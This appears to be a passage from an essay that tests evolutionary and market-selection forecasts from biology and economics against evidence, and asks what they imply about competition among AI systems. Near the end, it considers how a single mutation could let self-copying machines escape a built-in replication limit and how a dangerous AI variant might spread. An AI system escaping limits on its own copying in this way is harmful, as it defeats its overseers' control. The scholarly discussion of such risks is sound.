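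Group selection can sustain altruism only under narrow conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) describes a simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups do twice as well as purely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the dead. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If the groups have 50 members, or if the reduction in fitness is 6%, the selfish type takes over completely.

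George Williams objected on different grounds in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), arguing that biologists should not appeal to selection among groups where selection among individuals or genes already explains what they see. A bird that lays four eggs when it could lay eight may raise more chicks that way because it can feed only four. This restraint does not help the bird's neighbours, but it is easy to mistake for the kind Wynne-Edwards had in mind. Williams found that the apparent cases of that kind matched what was best for the individual fairly closely.

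Biologists mostly sided with the critics. Even Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, a review that defends group selection, counts the self-regulation of population size among the "dismal failures" of explanation by group advantage. (It counts biased sex ratios among the successes.)

Michael Wade then set up laboratory conditions for selection among groups to test whether it could ever be strong. He kept many separate populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days he chose the populations with the most adults, or in another treatment the fewest, and used them to found the next set. The treatments diverged within three or four rounds. He also ran comparisons with groups picked at random, with groups of relatives and with selection among individuals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, selection among groups produced a response beyond all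 of these. Goodnight lists a dozen such laboratory studies, on beetles, cress, rats, hens and microbes. Every one found a response, and the responses were larger than expected from the classical models.

Goodnight attributes the gap partly to how Wade founded new populations. Early models assumed that survivors from the chosen groups mix and then settle at random, which erases the differences between groups each time. Wade kept each chosen population together, so differences could build up. Goodnight attributes the rest of the gap to the way beetles affect one another, which influences population size but responds little to selection among individuals. In one experiment, he selected whole communities of two beetle species, and they responded. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. The differences in population size did not return even when he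 paired a selected species with an unselected partner.

Wynne-Edwards's 1962 argument failed because of a premise about population structure. It needed the benefits of restraint to go mainly to other restrained animals, and in most wild populations they don't. He also considered only the gentlest way for a population to stay small, which would have left a gap in the argument even if selection among groups had been strong. Selecting for an outcome favours whatever produces it. According to Yudkowsky's essay, when Wade selected beetles for low numbers, they did not lay fewer eggs, and the adults ate eggs and larvae. Goodnight's list does include the cannibalism rate among the traits in one of Wade's later experiments.

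### The expected fall in intelligence

In the 1930s some psychologists and geneticists expected the average intelligence of industrial nations to decline. The British psychologist Raymond Cattell made an unusually definite forecast in *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937). He had tested ten-year-olds in the city of Leicester and in rural Devon, and found that children with many siblings scored lower on average. He took intelligence to be largely inherited, concluded that average IQ would fall by about three points a generation, and called for eugenic policies to prevent it. All three of Lewontin's conditions appeared to hold.

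Two surveys in Scotland provided a very good test of the forecast. In June 1932 researchers gave an intelligence test to 87,498 Scottish children born in 1921, nearly everyone of that age at school. In June 1947 they gave the same test to 70,805 children born in 1936, largely to find out whether the predicted decline had begun. The average score rose from 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76. Children from larger families still scored lower in 1947, so the correlation behind the forecast still held.

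Cattell tested Leicester's ten-year-olds again in 1949, thirteen years after the original tests. His forecast implied that their average IQ would fall by a little over one point, but it had risen by about that much. James Flynn showed in 1984 that average scores in the United States had also risen, by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, and he later found gains in many other countries.

Cattell's forecast failed partly because its estimate of selection was wrong. A researcher who starts from schoolchildren and counts their siblings leaves out adults who had no children. In 1962 Higgins, Reed and Reed followed Minnesota families and included the childless. People with low IQ scores who had children had large families, but many had no children at all. Including them largely removed the overall reproductive advantage that Cattell's reasoning needed.

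Cattell's forecast that intelligence scores would fall failed mainly because people's surroundings changed. Researchers usually attribute the rise in scores to better schooling and health, smaller families and familiarity with tests, though they still argue about how much each contributed. American scores rose by about three points a decade, while Cattell had predicted a loss of three points a generation, so scores would have risen even if he had measured selection perfectly.

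Recent genetic work suggests that there was slight selection in the direction Cattell expected. Researchers now compute a polygenic score by adding up many small genetic differences, each weighted by its association with years of schooling. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that the average score among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade. They thought the whole genetic component of education might be falling two or three times as fast. For Americans of European descent born between 1931 and 1953, Jonathan Beauchamp estimated in 2016 that selection was reducing schooling by about six weeks per generation, and he warned against projecting the figure beyond one generation. Over the same period, Americans were staying in school for years longer than their grandparents had. Schooling is not the same as intelligence, and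 these scores also pick up some effects of family background. Still, *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017), a study of Alpine rodents, lists human educational attainment among the few good examples of evolution under way today.

In terms of the Price equation, Cattell overestimated the selection term and ignored the transmission term. Children grew up in different conditions from their parents, which changed them in the opposite direction from the one he predicted.

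### The paradox of stasis

Mismatches of this kind are common in wild animals, and biologists call them the paradox of stasis. They measure selection on a trait, confirm that the trait is heritable, and calculate the change that the breeder's equation predicts, but then do not find it. Body size is the standard example. Larger animals usually survive and reproduce better, and Bonnet and colleagues cite an average heritability for body mass of 0.33 across 151 estimates, so animals should be evolving larger bodies quickly. Kruuk (2017) writes in *A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size* that when the breeders' theory is applied to wild populations, "it flatly does not work".

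The vole study by Bonnet and colleagues shows in unusual detail how such a forecast goes wrong. The voles live among rocks at about 2,030 metres in the Swiss Alps, surrounded by forest, cliff and meadow, so the researchers could monitor nearly the whole population. Between 2006 and 2014 they made 3,382 captures of 937 animals, weighed them, and used DNA to work out their parentage. Heavier voles survived better and had more offspring. Adults weighed about 42 g, and average mass weighted by reproductive success was 0.86 g above the population average. With a heritability of 0.21 and a generation time of 1.2 years, the breeder's equation predicted that average mass would rise by 0.17 g a year.

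The voles' average mass rose by at most 0.08 g a year, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers used the family tree to compare relatives who had grown up in different conditions, which let them separate the heritable part of body mass from the rest. They found that voles with genes for a heavy body tended to have fewer offspring. The genetic component of mass was falling by 0.29 g a year (the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.07). A second method, which follows the estimated genetic values of successive cohorts, also showed a decline, but a less certain one of 0.07 g a year, with an interval that just includes zero. The voles were evolving to be smaller, while something in their surroundings, perhaps more food for each animal as numbers fell, kept their bodies about the same size.

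According to Kruuk's commentary, heavier voles only seemed fitter because the researchers first caught the young voles at different ages. Juveniles gained weight through the summer, so one first caught a month later was heavier and had already survived a month in which others died. Older juveniles were both heavier and more likely to reach the next census, so weight and survival would be correlated even if weight had no effect on survival.

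Bonnet and colleagues argue that selection was actually acting on how long a vole takes to finish growing. Voles grow at much the same rate whatever their final size, so those with genes for a large adult body need longer. If snow comes before they finish, they are more likely to die. In 2006 and 2007 the snow-free season was long, and final size made no difference to survival. From 2008 the season was shorter, and juveniles heading for a smaller adult size survived better. When the researchers used this selection in the breeder's equation instead of the misleading kind, they got a predicted decline of between 0.24 and 0.72 g a year, which fits what they found. They acknowledge that nobody has run an experiment on these voles, so snow and growing time are the likely cause but not a proven one.

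Weight varied among the voles and was heritable, and heavy voles did leave more young. The forecast failed because it wrongly assumed that their weight was the reason.

O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population*, found a similar pattern in Atlantic salmon in the Burrishoole catchment in the west of Ireland. They had lengths for 1,185 females that spawned in nine years between 1977 and 1989, and used DNA to count how many of each female's offspring returned from the sea as adults. Longer females had more returning offspring, and the heritability of length was 0.23. The breeder's equation predicted that average length would increase by 0.05 standard deviations per generation. The estimated genetic change was 0.002, and average length showed no trend. The researchers found no sign that genes for length were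 associated with having more offspring, and they estimated a 94% probability that some unmeasured factor had inflated the apparent selection.

The salmon are weaker evidence than the voles. The study spans about three generations, so the total predicted change was only about 0.15 standard deviations. The uncertainty ranges for the forecast (just above zero to 0.10 per generation) and the outcome (−0.03 to 0.04) also overlap. The fish may have been getting slightly larger across generations, but too slowly for the study to detect.

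A trait can change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. On the Scottish island of Hirta, heavier Soay sheep are more likely to survive the winter, and weight is heritable. Yet between 1985 and 2005 the adults got lighter by 100 to 200 g a year, while the genetic component of their weight appeared to rise by 5 to 10 g a year. The sheep likely shrank because winters became milder and grass grew better, so small sheep that would once have died survived and lowered the average. One team reported the genetic rise, but another showed that the statistics had understated the uncertainty. Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues (2022), in *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, then added ten more years of data and about 36,000 genetic markers, and concluded that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance. A forecast that the sheep's genes would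 shift towards heavier bodies would therefore probably have been right, even though the sheep themselves did not get heavier.

### Antibiotic resistance, up and down

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes would make them resistant. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, penicillin-resistant strains accounted for about one in seven *Staphylococcus aureus* infections in 1946 and more than half by 1948. Resistance has since emerged to almost every widely used antibiotic.

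This forecast was easier than the one about voles. We can tell without a family tree that surviving penicillin helps a bacterium reproduce in a patient who is taking it. The drug kills most of the competing bacteria, and the survivors copy themselves within hours and pass on their resistance almost without error. Resistance spreads even faster because bacteria also transfer resistance genes to unrelated neighbours through horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring.

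The same theory also seemed to offer a way to reverse resistance. Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth, because the cell has to maintain extra genes or use an altered protein. If doctors stopped prescribing a drug, the sensitive strains should therefore outgrow the resistant ones. Britain came close to testing this when worries about side effects led to restrictions on sulphonamides, an old class of antibiotics, and prescriptions fell from about 320,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999. Enne and colleagues (2001) compared samples of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the Royal London Hospital in those two years, and found that 39.7% were resistant to sulphonamides in 1991 and 46.0% in 1999.

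That fits the forecast badly. If resistance had slowed the bacteria's growth by just 0.1% per generation, and they went through only one generation a day, the resistant share should have fallen from 39.7% to under 4% over eight years. This calculation treats the bacteria as one closed population in which all the strains compete. In reality, resistant strains keep arriving from elsewhere, so resistance could have slowed growth more than the result suggests. But if the strains were competing at all, either resistance barely slowed growth or something else offset the effect.

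Enne and colleagues had a plausible explanation for why sulphonamide resistance persisted. The resistance genes often sat on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, and the same plasmids carried genes for resistance to other antibiotics that doctors were still prescribing. Each time one of those drugs killed the sensitive bacteria, bacteria with these plasmids survived and kept their sulphonamide resistance.

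Resistant bacteria can also regain lost growth without losing their resistance. In 1997 Schrag, Perrot and Levin studied *E. coli* that grew more slowly because they had become resistant to streptomycin. Without the drug, the bacteria acquired further mutations that restored most of the lost growth, rather than becoming sensitive again. In bacteria with those mutations, switching back to the sensitive version of the gene was itself harmful.

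Cutting antibiotic use does sometimes reduce resistance. Finnish doctors sharply reduced their use of erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, and resistance among group A streptococci, which cause many throat infections, fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. The forecast of decline was therefore reasonable. It assumed that resistance wasn't linked to other traits under selection and that it would keep putting bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug was absent. Each assumption holds for some drugs and some bacteria. Removing whatever first made a trait spread may not remove the trait, particularly if it has since become linked to something that people still select for.

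### Forecasts that held

Breeders have the best record at predicting the effects of selection. One team raised chickens from two strains left unselected since 1957 and 1978, alongside a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks they weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg, respectively. All the chickens ate the same feed, so the difference has to come from breeding. Hunter and colleagues note that the breeder's equation is usually reasonably accurate for farm animals, crops and laboratory experiments, unlike in the wild.

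Even in controlled breeding, predictions may need adjusting as selection proceeds. Bell and Burris (1973) selected flour beetles on two related traits for nine generations, in every combination of larger and smaller. The results agreed with theory after they adjusted it for changes during the experiment, because heritability fell in all the selected lines. Other selection can also oppose the breeder's. In *Artificial selection for 18-day pupa weight and opposing simulated natural selection* (1980), the experimenters selected beetles for heavy pupae while arranging for parents with genes for heavy pupae to have fewer offspring. The response was smaller than in beetles without this opposing selection, and one line had stopped responding by the tenth generation.

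A few forecasts have held in the wild too. On the Scottish island of Rum, red deer gave birth 12.3 days earlier at the end of a 45-year study than at the start. Females that calve early have more calves over their lives, and the date is modestly heritable (0.17). From this, Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2019), in *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, calculated that selection should have advanced births by 1.45 days. Their most cautious estimate of the actual genetic change was an advance of 2.1 days. The interval around that estimate runs from 4.5 days earlier to 0.7 days later, and chance alone produced an advance at least as large in 9% of simulations, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

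The deer also show that a controller can interfere with selection unintentionally. Selection was strong enough to predict an advance of about two days among females that died naturally, but it was weak among those that died in culls, and their predicted advance was roughly zero.

*Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Teplitsky and colleagues, 2023) uses 8,032 arrival dates for 1,715 common terns, recorded by antennas that detect the birds' implanted tags at a colony on the German North Sea coast. Over 27 years, the terns' arrival shifted 9.3 days earlier. About 5% of that shift, roughly half a day, was genetic, which broadly matched the genetic change predicted from selection.

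| Population and trait | Change predicted from selection | Estimated genetic change | Change in the trait itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow voles, body mass | +0.17 g a year | −0.29 g a year | no clear change |
| Salmon, female length | +0.05 SD a generation | about zero | no clear change |
| Soay sheep, adult weight | heavier | heavier | lighter |
| Red deer, birth date | 1.45 days earlier | 2.1 days earlier | 12.3 days earlier |
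| Common terns, arrival date | earlier | about 0.5 days earlier | 9.3 days earlier |

The last two columns show that evolution accounts for only a small part of the change in the successful cases, about a twentieth in the terns and perhaps a sixth in the deer. Most of the rest reflects animals adjusting to their surroundings, including a warmer climate. A forecast of the birth dates from selection alone would have got the direction right but the amount wrong by a factor of eight. Even the direction would have been right partly by luck, because the environment happened to push the same way as selection, which it did not do in the sheep.

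The main difference between the forecasts that held and those that failed is that, for the ones that held, somebody had good grounds for thinking the trait itself caused the reproduction. Breeders know this because they choose the parents by the trait. With antibiotics, how the drug selects for resistance is well understood. In the deer and the terns, predictions from the trait and from its genes agreed. In the voles and the salmon they disagreed, which is how the researchers found the error. The successful forecasts in the wild also covered only about six generations of deer and three or four of terns. Where a forecast held for longer, as with the chickens, people renewed the selection every generation and could remeasure heritability as it changed.

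These cases don't give a failure rate, because they aren't a representative sample. Wynne-Edwards and Cattell are famous partly because they were wrong, and stasis attracts study because it is a puzzle. Few papers are written just to report that insects evolved resistance to a new insecticide, as expected. The wild studies are also unrepresentative, since they need decades of records on animals that researchers can mark, recapture and place in a family tree. In practice, this limits them to a few species of birds, mammals and fish. Moiron and colleagues knew of only three earlier long-term studies of wild vertebrates that had found genetic change behind a response to climate and had handled the uncertainty properly. Bonnet and colleagues suggest in the deer paper that evidence is scarce partly because few people have looked for it. Kruuk's remark that predictions almost never fit is the nearest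 thing to an overall verdict, but it applies to wild animals, not to bacteria in a hospital or hens on a farm. Anyone who uses the failures or the successes to predict something about AI first has to show which of those situations AI resembles.

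## Selection forecasts in economics that failed, and some that held

Companies decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, largely according to what customers and investors will pay for. Selection among these systems therefore happens mostly through firms and markets, and economists have made forecasts about how selection works there. The best known, the market-selection hypothesis, is that competition removes firms that fail to maximise profit. Hendrycks relies on a similar idea when he argues that competition leaves AI developers little choice about which systems to copy.

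### Survivors and maximisers

By the 1940s economists were arguing over whether firms maximise profit, since many businessmen told researchers that they just added a customary markup to their costs. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could make predictions without settling the matter. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, without any traveller changing course.

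Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise and every owner says they will not adjust their workforce, firms that already use less labour per machine still gain a cost advantage. More of them survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour per machine than the average firm did before.

Alchian claimed only that firms with some profit survive and firms with losses disappear. To survive, a firm has to beat its actual rivals, and the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Luck can also keep a firm going for a very long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's survival for a century is therefore poor evidence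 of skill unless we know how many firms started when it did.

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, quotes the central passage: "Let the apparent immediate determinant of business behavior be anything at all". Friedman reasoned that a firm whose habits happen to match what a profit maximiser would do will prosper and expand, while any other firm will lose resources unless someone outside keeps adding more. The paper notes that Alchian's version was much milder, because it held only that selection would produce relatively good firms.

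Alchian's version predicts the direction in which a population of firms will change, while Friedman's predicts where the change will end. Friedman's prediction requires that some firm already behaves like a maximiser and that selection has time to finish.

### What the forecast has to assume

In Alchian's example, the economist can predict which road drivers will end up on only because he knows which road has petrol. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that an economist who wants to predict which firms survive must likewise know what makes a firm profitable. If economists can find that out, she argued, so can the people who run firms, who will then deliberately change what they do. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, writes that Penrose also had a political objection: she thought biological analogies gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and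 drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory didn't depend on biology and that he had used it only to explain the theory.

Selection can still occur if Penrose is right, since even deliberate plans can fail, but its results are harder to forecast. AI developers can see which of their products sell and which have caused scandals, and they redesign them accordingly, so a forecaster has to predict the redesigns as well as the sales.

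Sidney Winter took up Friedman's claim in a doctoral thesis at Yale in the early 1960s. Looking back in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter 2016), he recalls that he built simple models of an evolving industry and found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. Winter later developed the criticism with Richard Nelson. Three of the assumptions matter most here:

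- Firms must have stable routines, meaning habits of pricing, hiring or production that last. If a firm hits on the best output by accident this year and changes it next year, its success does nothing to make that output more common.
- Growth must follow profit. A very profitable firm whose owner spends the profit on yachts will not take market share from anyone.
- Conditions must be steady. Nelson and Winter warned that a rule which earns the most in one market may not earn the most in another.

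These are economic versions of inheritance, a link between having the trait and spreading, and steady pressure. Hodgson remarks in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) that Winter's critique is less well known than the essay it criticises. Winter calls the selection claim a "crutch" for theories that assume optimal behaviour in *Competition and Selection* (1987).

Growing firms can also upset the steady conditions that selection needs. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled an economy in which firms can invest only what they have earned. Under reasonable conditions, profit maximisers drove out the rest. But as the successful firms grew, they produced more, which changed prices and the ranking of firms by profit. In some of the examples, the economy cycled or moved chaotically and never settled into the efficient state that the selection hypothesis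 was supposed to justify. When the model allowed outside investment, investors with mistaken expectations could keep badly run firms in business indefinitely, and in some cases these investors grew richer.

Even the assumption that profit helps a firm survive has an exception. Dutta and Radner (1999) considered firms that divide their earnings between reserves and payments to their owners. A firm that maximises the expected value of those payments keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that keeps more is worth less to its owners but is likely to last longer. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), the rules that maximise the chance of long-run survival are therefore not the ones that maximise expected profit.

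### Unproductive firms that stay in business

If competition quickly removed inefficient firms, the firms making any given product should be about equally efficient. Chad Syverson tested this in 2004 using 1977 census records of American factories, divided into more than 400 narrow industries. He calculated each factory's total factor productivity, which is its output relative to the combined labour, capital and materials it used. In the average industry, a factory at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs.

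In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found wider productivity gaps in China and India, with ratios of around five to one. They calculated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if capital and labour moved between factories until their returns varied only as much as in the United States. Hsieh and Klenow attribute the gaps to policies and other distortions that give some firms more capital and labour than their efficiency warrants and others less. Later work has traced part of the measured spread to data errors, but no correction has eliminated the gaps.

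Productivity gaps between factories last longer than any particular factory's place in the ranking. In a 2011 survey of the research, Syverson reported that a factory typically keeps 60–80% of its productivity lead or deficit from one year to the next. At 70%, only about a sixth of a lead would be left after five years, though measurement error makes leads look less durable than they are. A single year's rankings therefore overstate the lasting differences that selection can act on.

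Competition reduces productivity gaps between producers where customers can switch easily. Syverson found smaller gaps in industries whose products were better substitutes for one another. He also studied ready-mixed concrete, which trucks cannot carry far before it hardens, and found that areas with denser construction activity had higher average productivity and smaller gaps between plants. A builder with many plants nearby can avoid the worst of them. Switching AI models is often much easier than finding another concrete plant, so selection among models may well be stronger than in most manufacturing.

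Alex Coad tested whether growth follows profit in a 2007 study of French manufacturing firms between 1996 and 2004. More profitable firms did grow faster afterwards, but so slightly that Coad thought it might be more useful to treat profit and growth as unrelated. Suppose one type of firm earns ten percentage points more on its capital than its rivals and starts with 10% of the market. It will have half the market in a little over 20 years if it turns the whole advantage into faster growth, but will need more than 200 years if it turns only a tenth of the advantage into growth.

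Bloom and colleagues (2013) studied textile mills near Mumbai and found one reason for the weak link. They gave a random group of mills free advice from a consulting firm on practices that factories elsewhere had used for decades, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The mills had not adopted these practices earlier, partly because their owners had not heard of them or did not believe they would raise profits. Better-managed rivals had not driven the mills out of business either. Owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so a firm's size depended more on how many male relatives the owner had than on how well the firm was run.

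Markets may also select for something other than efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American producers of fairly uniform goods, including concrete, white bread and cardboard boxes, whose prices and quantities they could measure separately. Efficient producers tended to charge less, so measures based on revenue had understated their efficiency. Both efficiency and demand helped a producer survive, but demand mattered more, so an inefficient bakery with loyal customers could outlast a more efficient one without them.

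The selection forecast failed in these cases mainly because growth did not closely follow profit, and profit did not depend on efficiency alone. This weakens Hendrycks's claim that competition leaves developers little choice. If factories can stay open while producing half as much as their best rivals from the same inputs, an AI developer could probably bear a modest extra cost for safety without going out of business. But weak selection is also slow to remove a developer whose products are worse than they look. Leading AI developers have also run at a loss for years on investors' money, which Friedman mentioned as the exception.

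### Traders with mistaken beliefs

Friedman and others expected financial markets to work the same way. Investors who misjudge the odds should lose money to those who judge them correctly, until the mistaken investors have too little left to affect prices.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1991 that overconfident investors could instead come to dominate. A simplified version shows how. Suppose shares return $\mu$ more per year than a safe account on average, with variance $\sigma^2$ around that average. A cautious investor puts a share $a = \mu/(\gamma v)$ of their wealth into shares, where $\gamma$ measures how much they dislike risk and $v$ is what they believe the variance to be. Over the long run, their wealth typically grows faster than the safe account by

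$$g = a\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\sigma^2.$$

Take $\mu$ = 6%, $\sigma^2$ = 0.04 and $\gamma$ = 3. A share above 100% means that the investor borrows to buy more.

| Variance the investor expects | Share of wealth in shares | Long-run growth above the safe account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (correct) | 50% | 2.5% a year |
| 0.02 | 100% | 4.0% a year |
| 0.008 | 250% | 2.5% a year |
| 0.005 | 400% | −8.0% a year |

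An investor who thinks the variance of returns is half its true value will typically have about twice as much wealth after 50 years as one who estimates it correctly, provided both save the same share of their wealth. The correct investor deliberately gave up some growth to reduce risk, but selection among investors rewards growth regardless of their attitudes to risk. Investors who underestimate the variance fall behind only if they do so by more than a factor of five.

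This result assumes that the investors' trades do not affect prices. In their 2007 survey, Blume and Easley point out that if mistaken traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes and others could profit from them. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000, and Blume and Easley more generally in 2006, that the original forecast is then correct under certain conditions. The total amount of goods must stay within fixed bounds, and markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. In that case each trader has a survival index, which in the simplest case is

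$$k_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_{i,s}},$$

where $\beta_i$ measures the trader's patience (the weight they give to the next period's consumption relative to this one's), $p_s$ is the true probability of event $s$, and $q_{i,s}$ is the probability that the trader gives it. The sum is zero for correct beliefs and positive for any others. Only traders with the highest index survive in the long run, and their attitude to risk makes no difference.

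For example, two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, which one of them believes lands heads 60% of the time. The mistaken trader's index is 0.020 lower than the other's. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about preferences, the mistaken trader's consumption relative to the other's typically halves every 34 tosses. But if the mistaken trader has a patience of 0.98 and the other has 0.95, the difference in patience raises the mistaken trader's index by 0.031 relative to the other's. This outweighs the 0.020 lost to the wrong belief, so the mistaken trader survives. Selection therefore reliably favors accurate beliefs only between equally patient traders.

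The conditions also matter because real markets are incomplete. For example, people cannot insure against most of what may happen to their careers. Blume and Easley give cases in which optimists push up the price of an asset until accurate traders sensibly spend more now and save less, and the accurate traders disappear as a result.

Evidence from investors suggests that elimination is incomplete at best. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000) examined the accounts of 66,465 households at an American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. Selection cannot eliminate a trait that keeps entering the population from outside, and here new households open accounts all the time, while existing ones can keep trailing the market because they add money from their wages.

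### Employers who discriminate

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker modelled prejudice as a cost that an employer is willing to pay. Suppose black workers are as productive as white workers but earn 10% less because many employers avoid hiring them. If wages make up 60% of costs for an employer who hires only white workers, a rival who hires only black workers has costs 6% lower and can charge less. Under strong competition, unprejudiced firms should expand and bid up black workers' wages until the gap closes. Kenneth Arrow later objected that the theory predicted the absence of the discrimination it was meant to explain.

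Kerwin Charles and Jonathan Guryan tested a subtler part of the theory in 2008. If black workers make up 10% of a workforce, they can mostly work for the least prejudiced tenth of employers. The wage gap should then depend on how prejudiced the most prejudiced employer in that tenth is, not on the most prejudiced employers overall. Charles and Guryan measured prejudice in each American state from white people's answers to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2004. Wage gaps were larger in states where the less prejudiced white people were more prejudiced than their counterparts elsewhere, but the views of the most prejudiced people had no effect. They estimated that prejudice could account for up to a quarter of the racial wage gap.

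Competition therefore seems to have protected black workers from the worst employers, as Becker expected, without removing the effect of prejudice. One explanation is that an owner who dislikes working with black people may not gain much by selling the firm, because the owner will still meet them in a job elsewhere.

Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner (2014) followed new firms in Austria to see which ones closed. They treated a low share of women employees, compared with the industry average, as a sign of discrimination. New firms with very low shares closed about 18 months earlier than those with a median share, while firms with unusually many women did no better than the median. Low-share firms that survived hired more women over time, so both selection and learning moved the population in the direction Becker predicted. A low share is an imperfect measure of prejudice, however, since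 a badly connected or badly run firm might also struggle to recruit women.

Discrimination has nevertheless survived among very large firms. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest American employers, assigning the names at random. Applicants with distinctively black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names, against a contact rate of about 25%. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. More profitable firms discriminated less, which fits Becker's theory, but the correlation does not show that discrimination reduced profits.

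In several of these tests, competition reduced discrimination, as Becker forecast, but people who took him to mean that competition would eliminate it were wrong. Their reading assumed too large a penalty for discriminating. A company that ignores a few good applicants loses little compared with what it gains from a famous brand or a thousand well-placed shops. If its customers are prejudiced, discrimination may even be profitable, and competition will then preserve it. Similarly, a harmful trait in an AI product could survive for decades if its commercial cost is small and the product is otherwise successful, and a harmful trait that customers like could spread.

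Protection from competition can also prevent the penalty. For much of the twentieth century, American states restricted where banks could open branches. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan (2001) found that after states lifted the restrictions, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by 3%, and women's share of management jobs rose. Banks had apparently been sharing their protected profits mainly with men.

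### New shops for old

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) used census records of individual shops to trace the sources of labour productivity growth in American retailing between 1987 and 1997. Nearly all of the growth came from new shops replacing closing ones, because the shops that opened were much more productive than those that closed. Improvement inside shops that stayed open and movement of business between them contributed very little.

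That result clearly supports the idea that market selection can improve a whole industry. In American manufacturing, however, an earlier study by the same researchers found that replacement accounted for only about a quarter of productivity growth between 1977 and 1987. Much of the rest came from improvements inside existing factories.

The retail forecast held because a chain with a good layout, stock system and supplier network could use its profits to open more branches that worked in much the same way. Foster and her colleagues found that much of the replacement took place within firms, as chains closed some branches and opened others. Head offices chose which shops to copy, so the process resembled selective breeding more than natural selection, even though customers ultimately decided which chains could afford to expand. AI companies make a similar choice when they replace one model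 with another.

Success in this case meant only higher sales per worker. No one could have worked out from a productivity forecast whether shopkeepers, employees or town centres would be better off.

### Whether corporations evolve

Selection among firms can change an industry in a decade even if it cannot build anything complicated. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that corporations are selected but do not evolve in the sense that matters for complex adaptations. Incompetent firms go bankrupt, so surviving firms are more competent than a random sample of all firms ever started. Stars are selected too, since those that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible tonight. But stars do not pass their longevity on to other stars, so astronomers should not expect to find parts inside them that look designed to make them last.

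Corporations sometimes spin off new companies, but Yudkowsky doubts that the new companies resemble their parents closely enough for the effects of selection to accumulate. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be duplicated. If the resemblance fades after four generations, those effects can accumulate for at most four generations. Cells, by comparison, copy DNA with about one error per hundred million letters.

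Yudkowsky also compares how much information design and bankruptcy each contribute to a company. One bit is enough to pick one of two equally likely possibilities. About half of new American businesses close within five years, so knowing that a firm has survived that long tells us roughly one bit about it. A supply chain or an accounting system takes hundreds or thousands of bits to specify. Nearly all of those must come from the people who designed it, because bankruptcy adds only a handful.

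Yudkowsky argues that selection alone produces complex adaptations only if entities replicate, differ widely in both their traits and their reproduction, and pass on their traits accurately over many generations. Those traits must also stay correlated with reproduction, and frequent births must replace a large part of the population. All of this must continue through many rounds. These conditions are much stricter than Lewontin's, and corporations clearly fail the one about inheritance.

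In a comment below the essay, a reader accepts that these conditions may be necessary for complex structures, but points out that one round of selection can still matter a great deal. Suppose engineers build tiny self-copying robots with a circuit that stops them from copying further. If a single mutation breaks the circuit in one robot and its descendants inherit the fault, they could multiply without limit. Selection didn't have to build anything new, because the robots could already copy themselves and the mutation only removed what was stopping them. The reader also cites Hanson's colonists, among whom a rare type present from the start could come to dominate the frontier without becoming more complex.

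This reply is convincing, and the retail figures support it. People designed the new shops, selection determined which designs spread, and the sector changed enormously without thousands of generations. The reply holds only if the dangerous variant already exists or is one small step away, but AI engineers might build it themselves.

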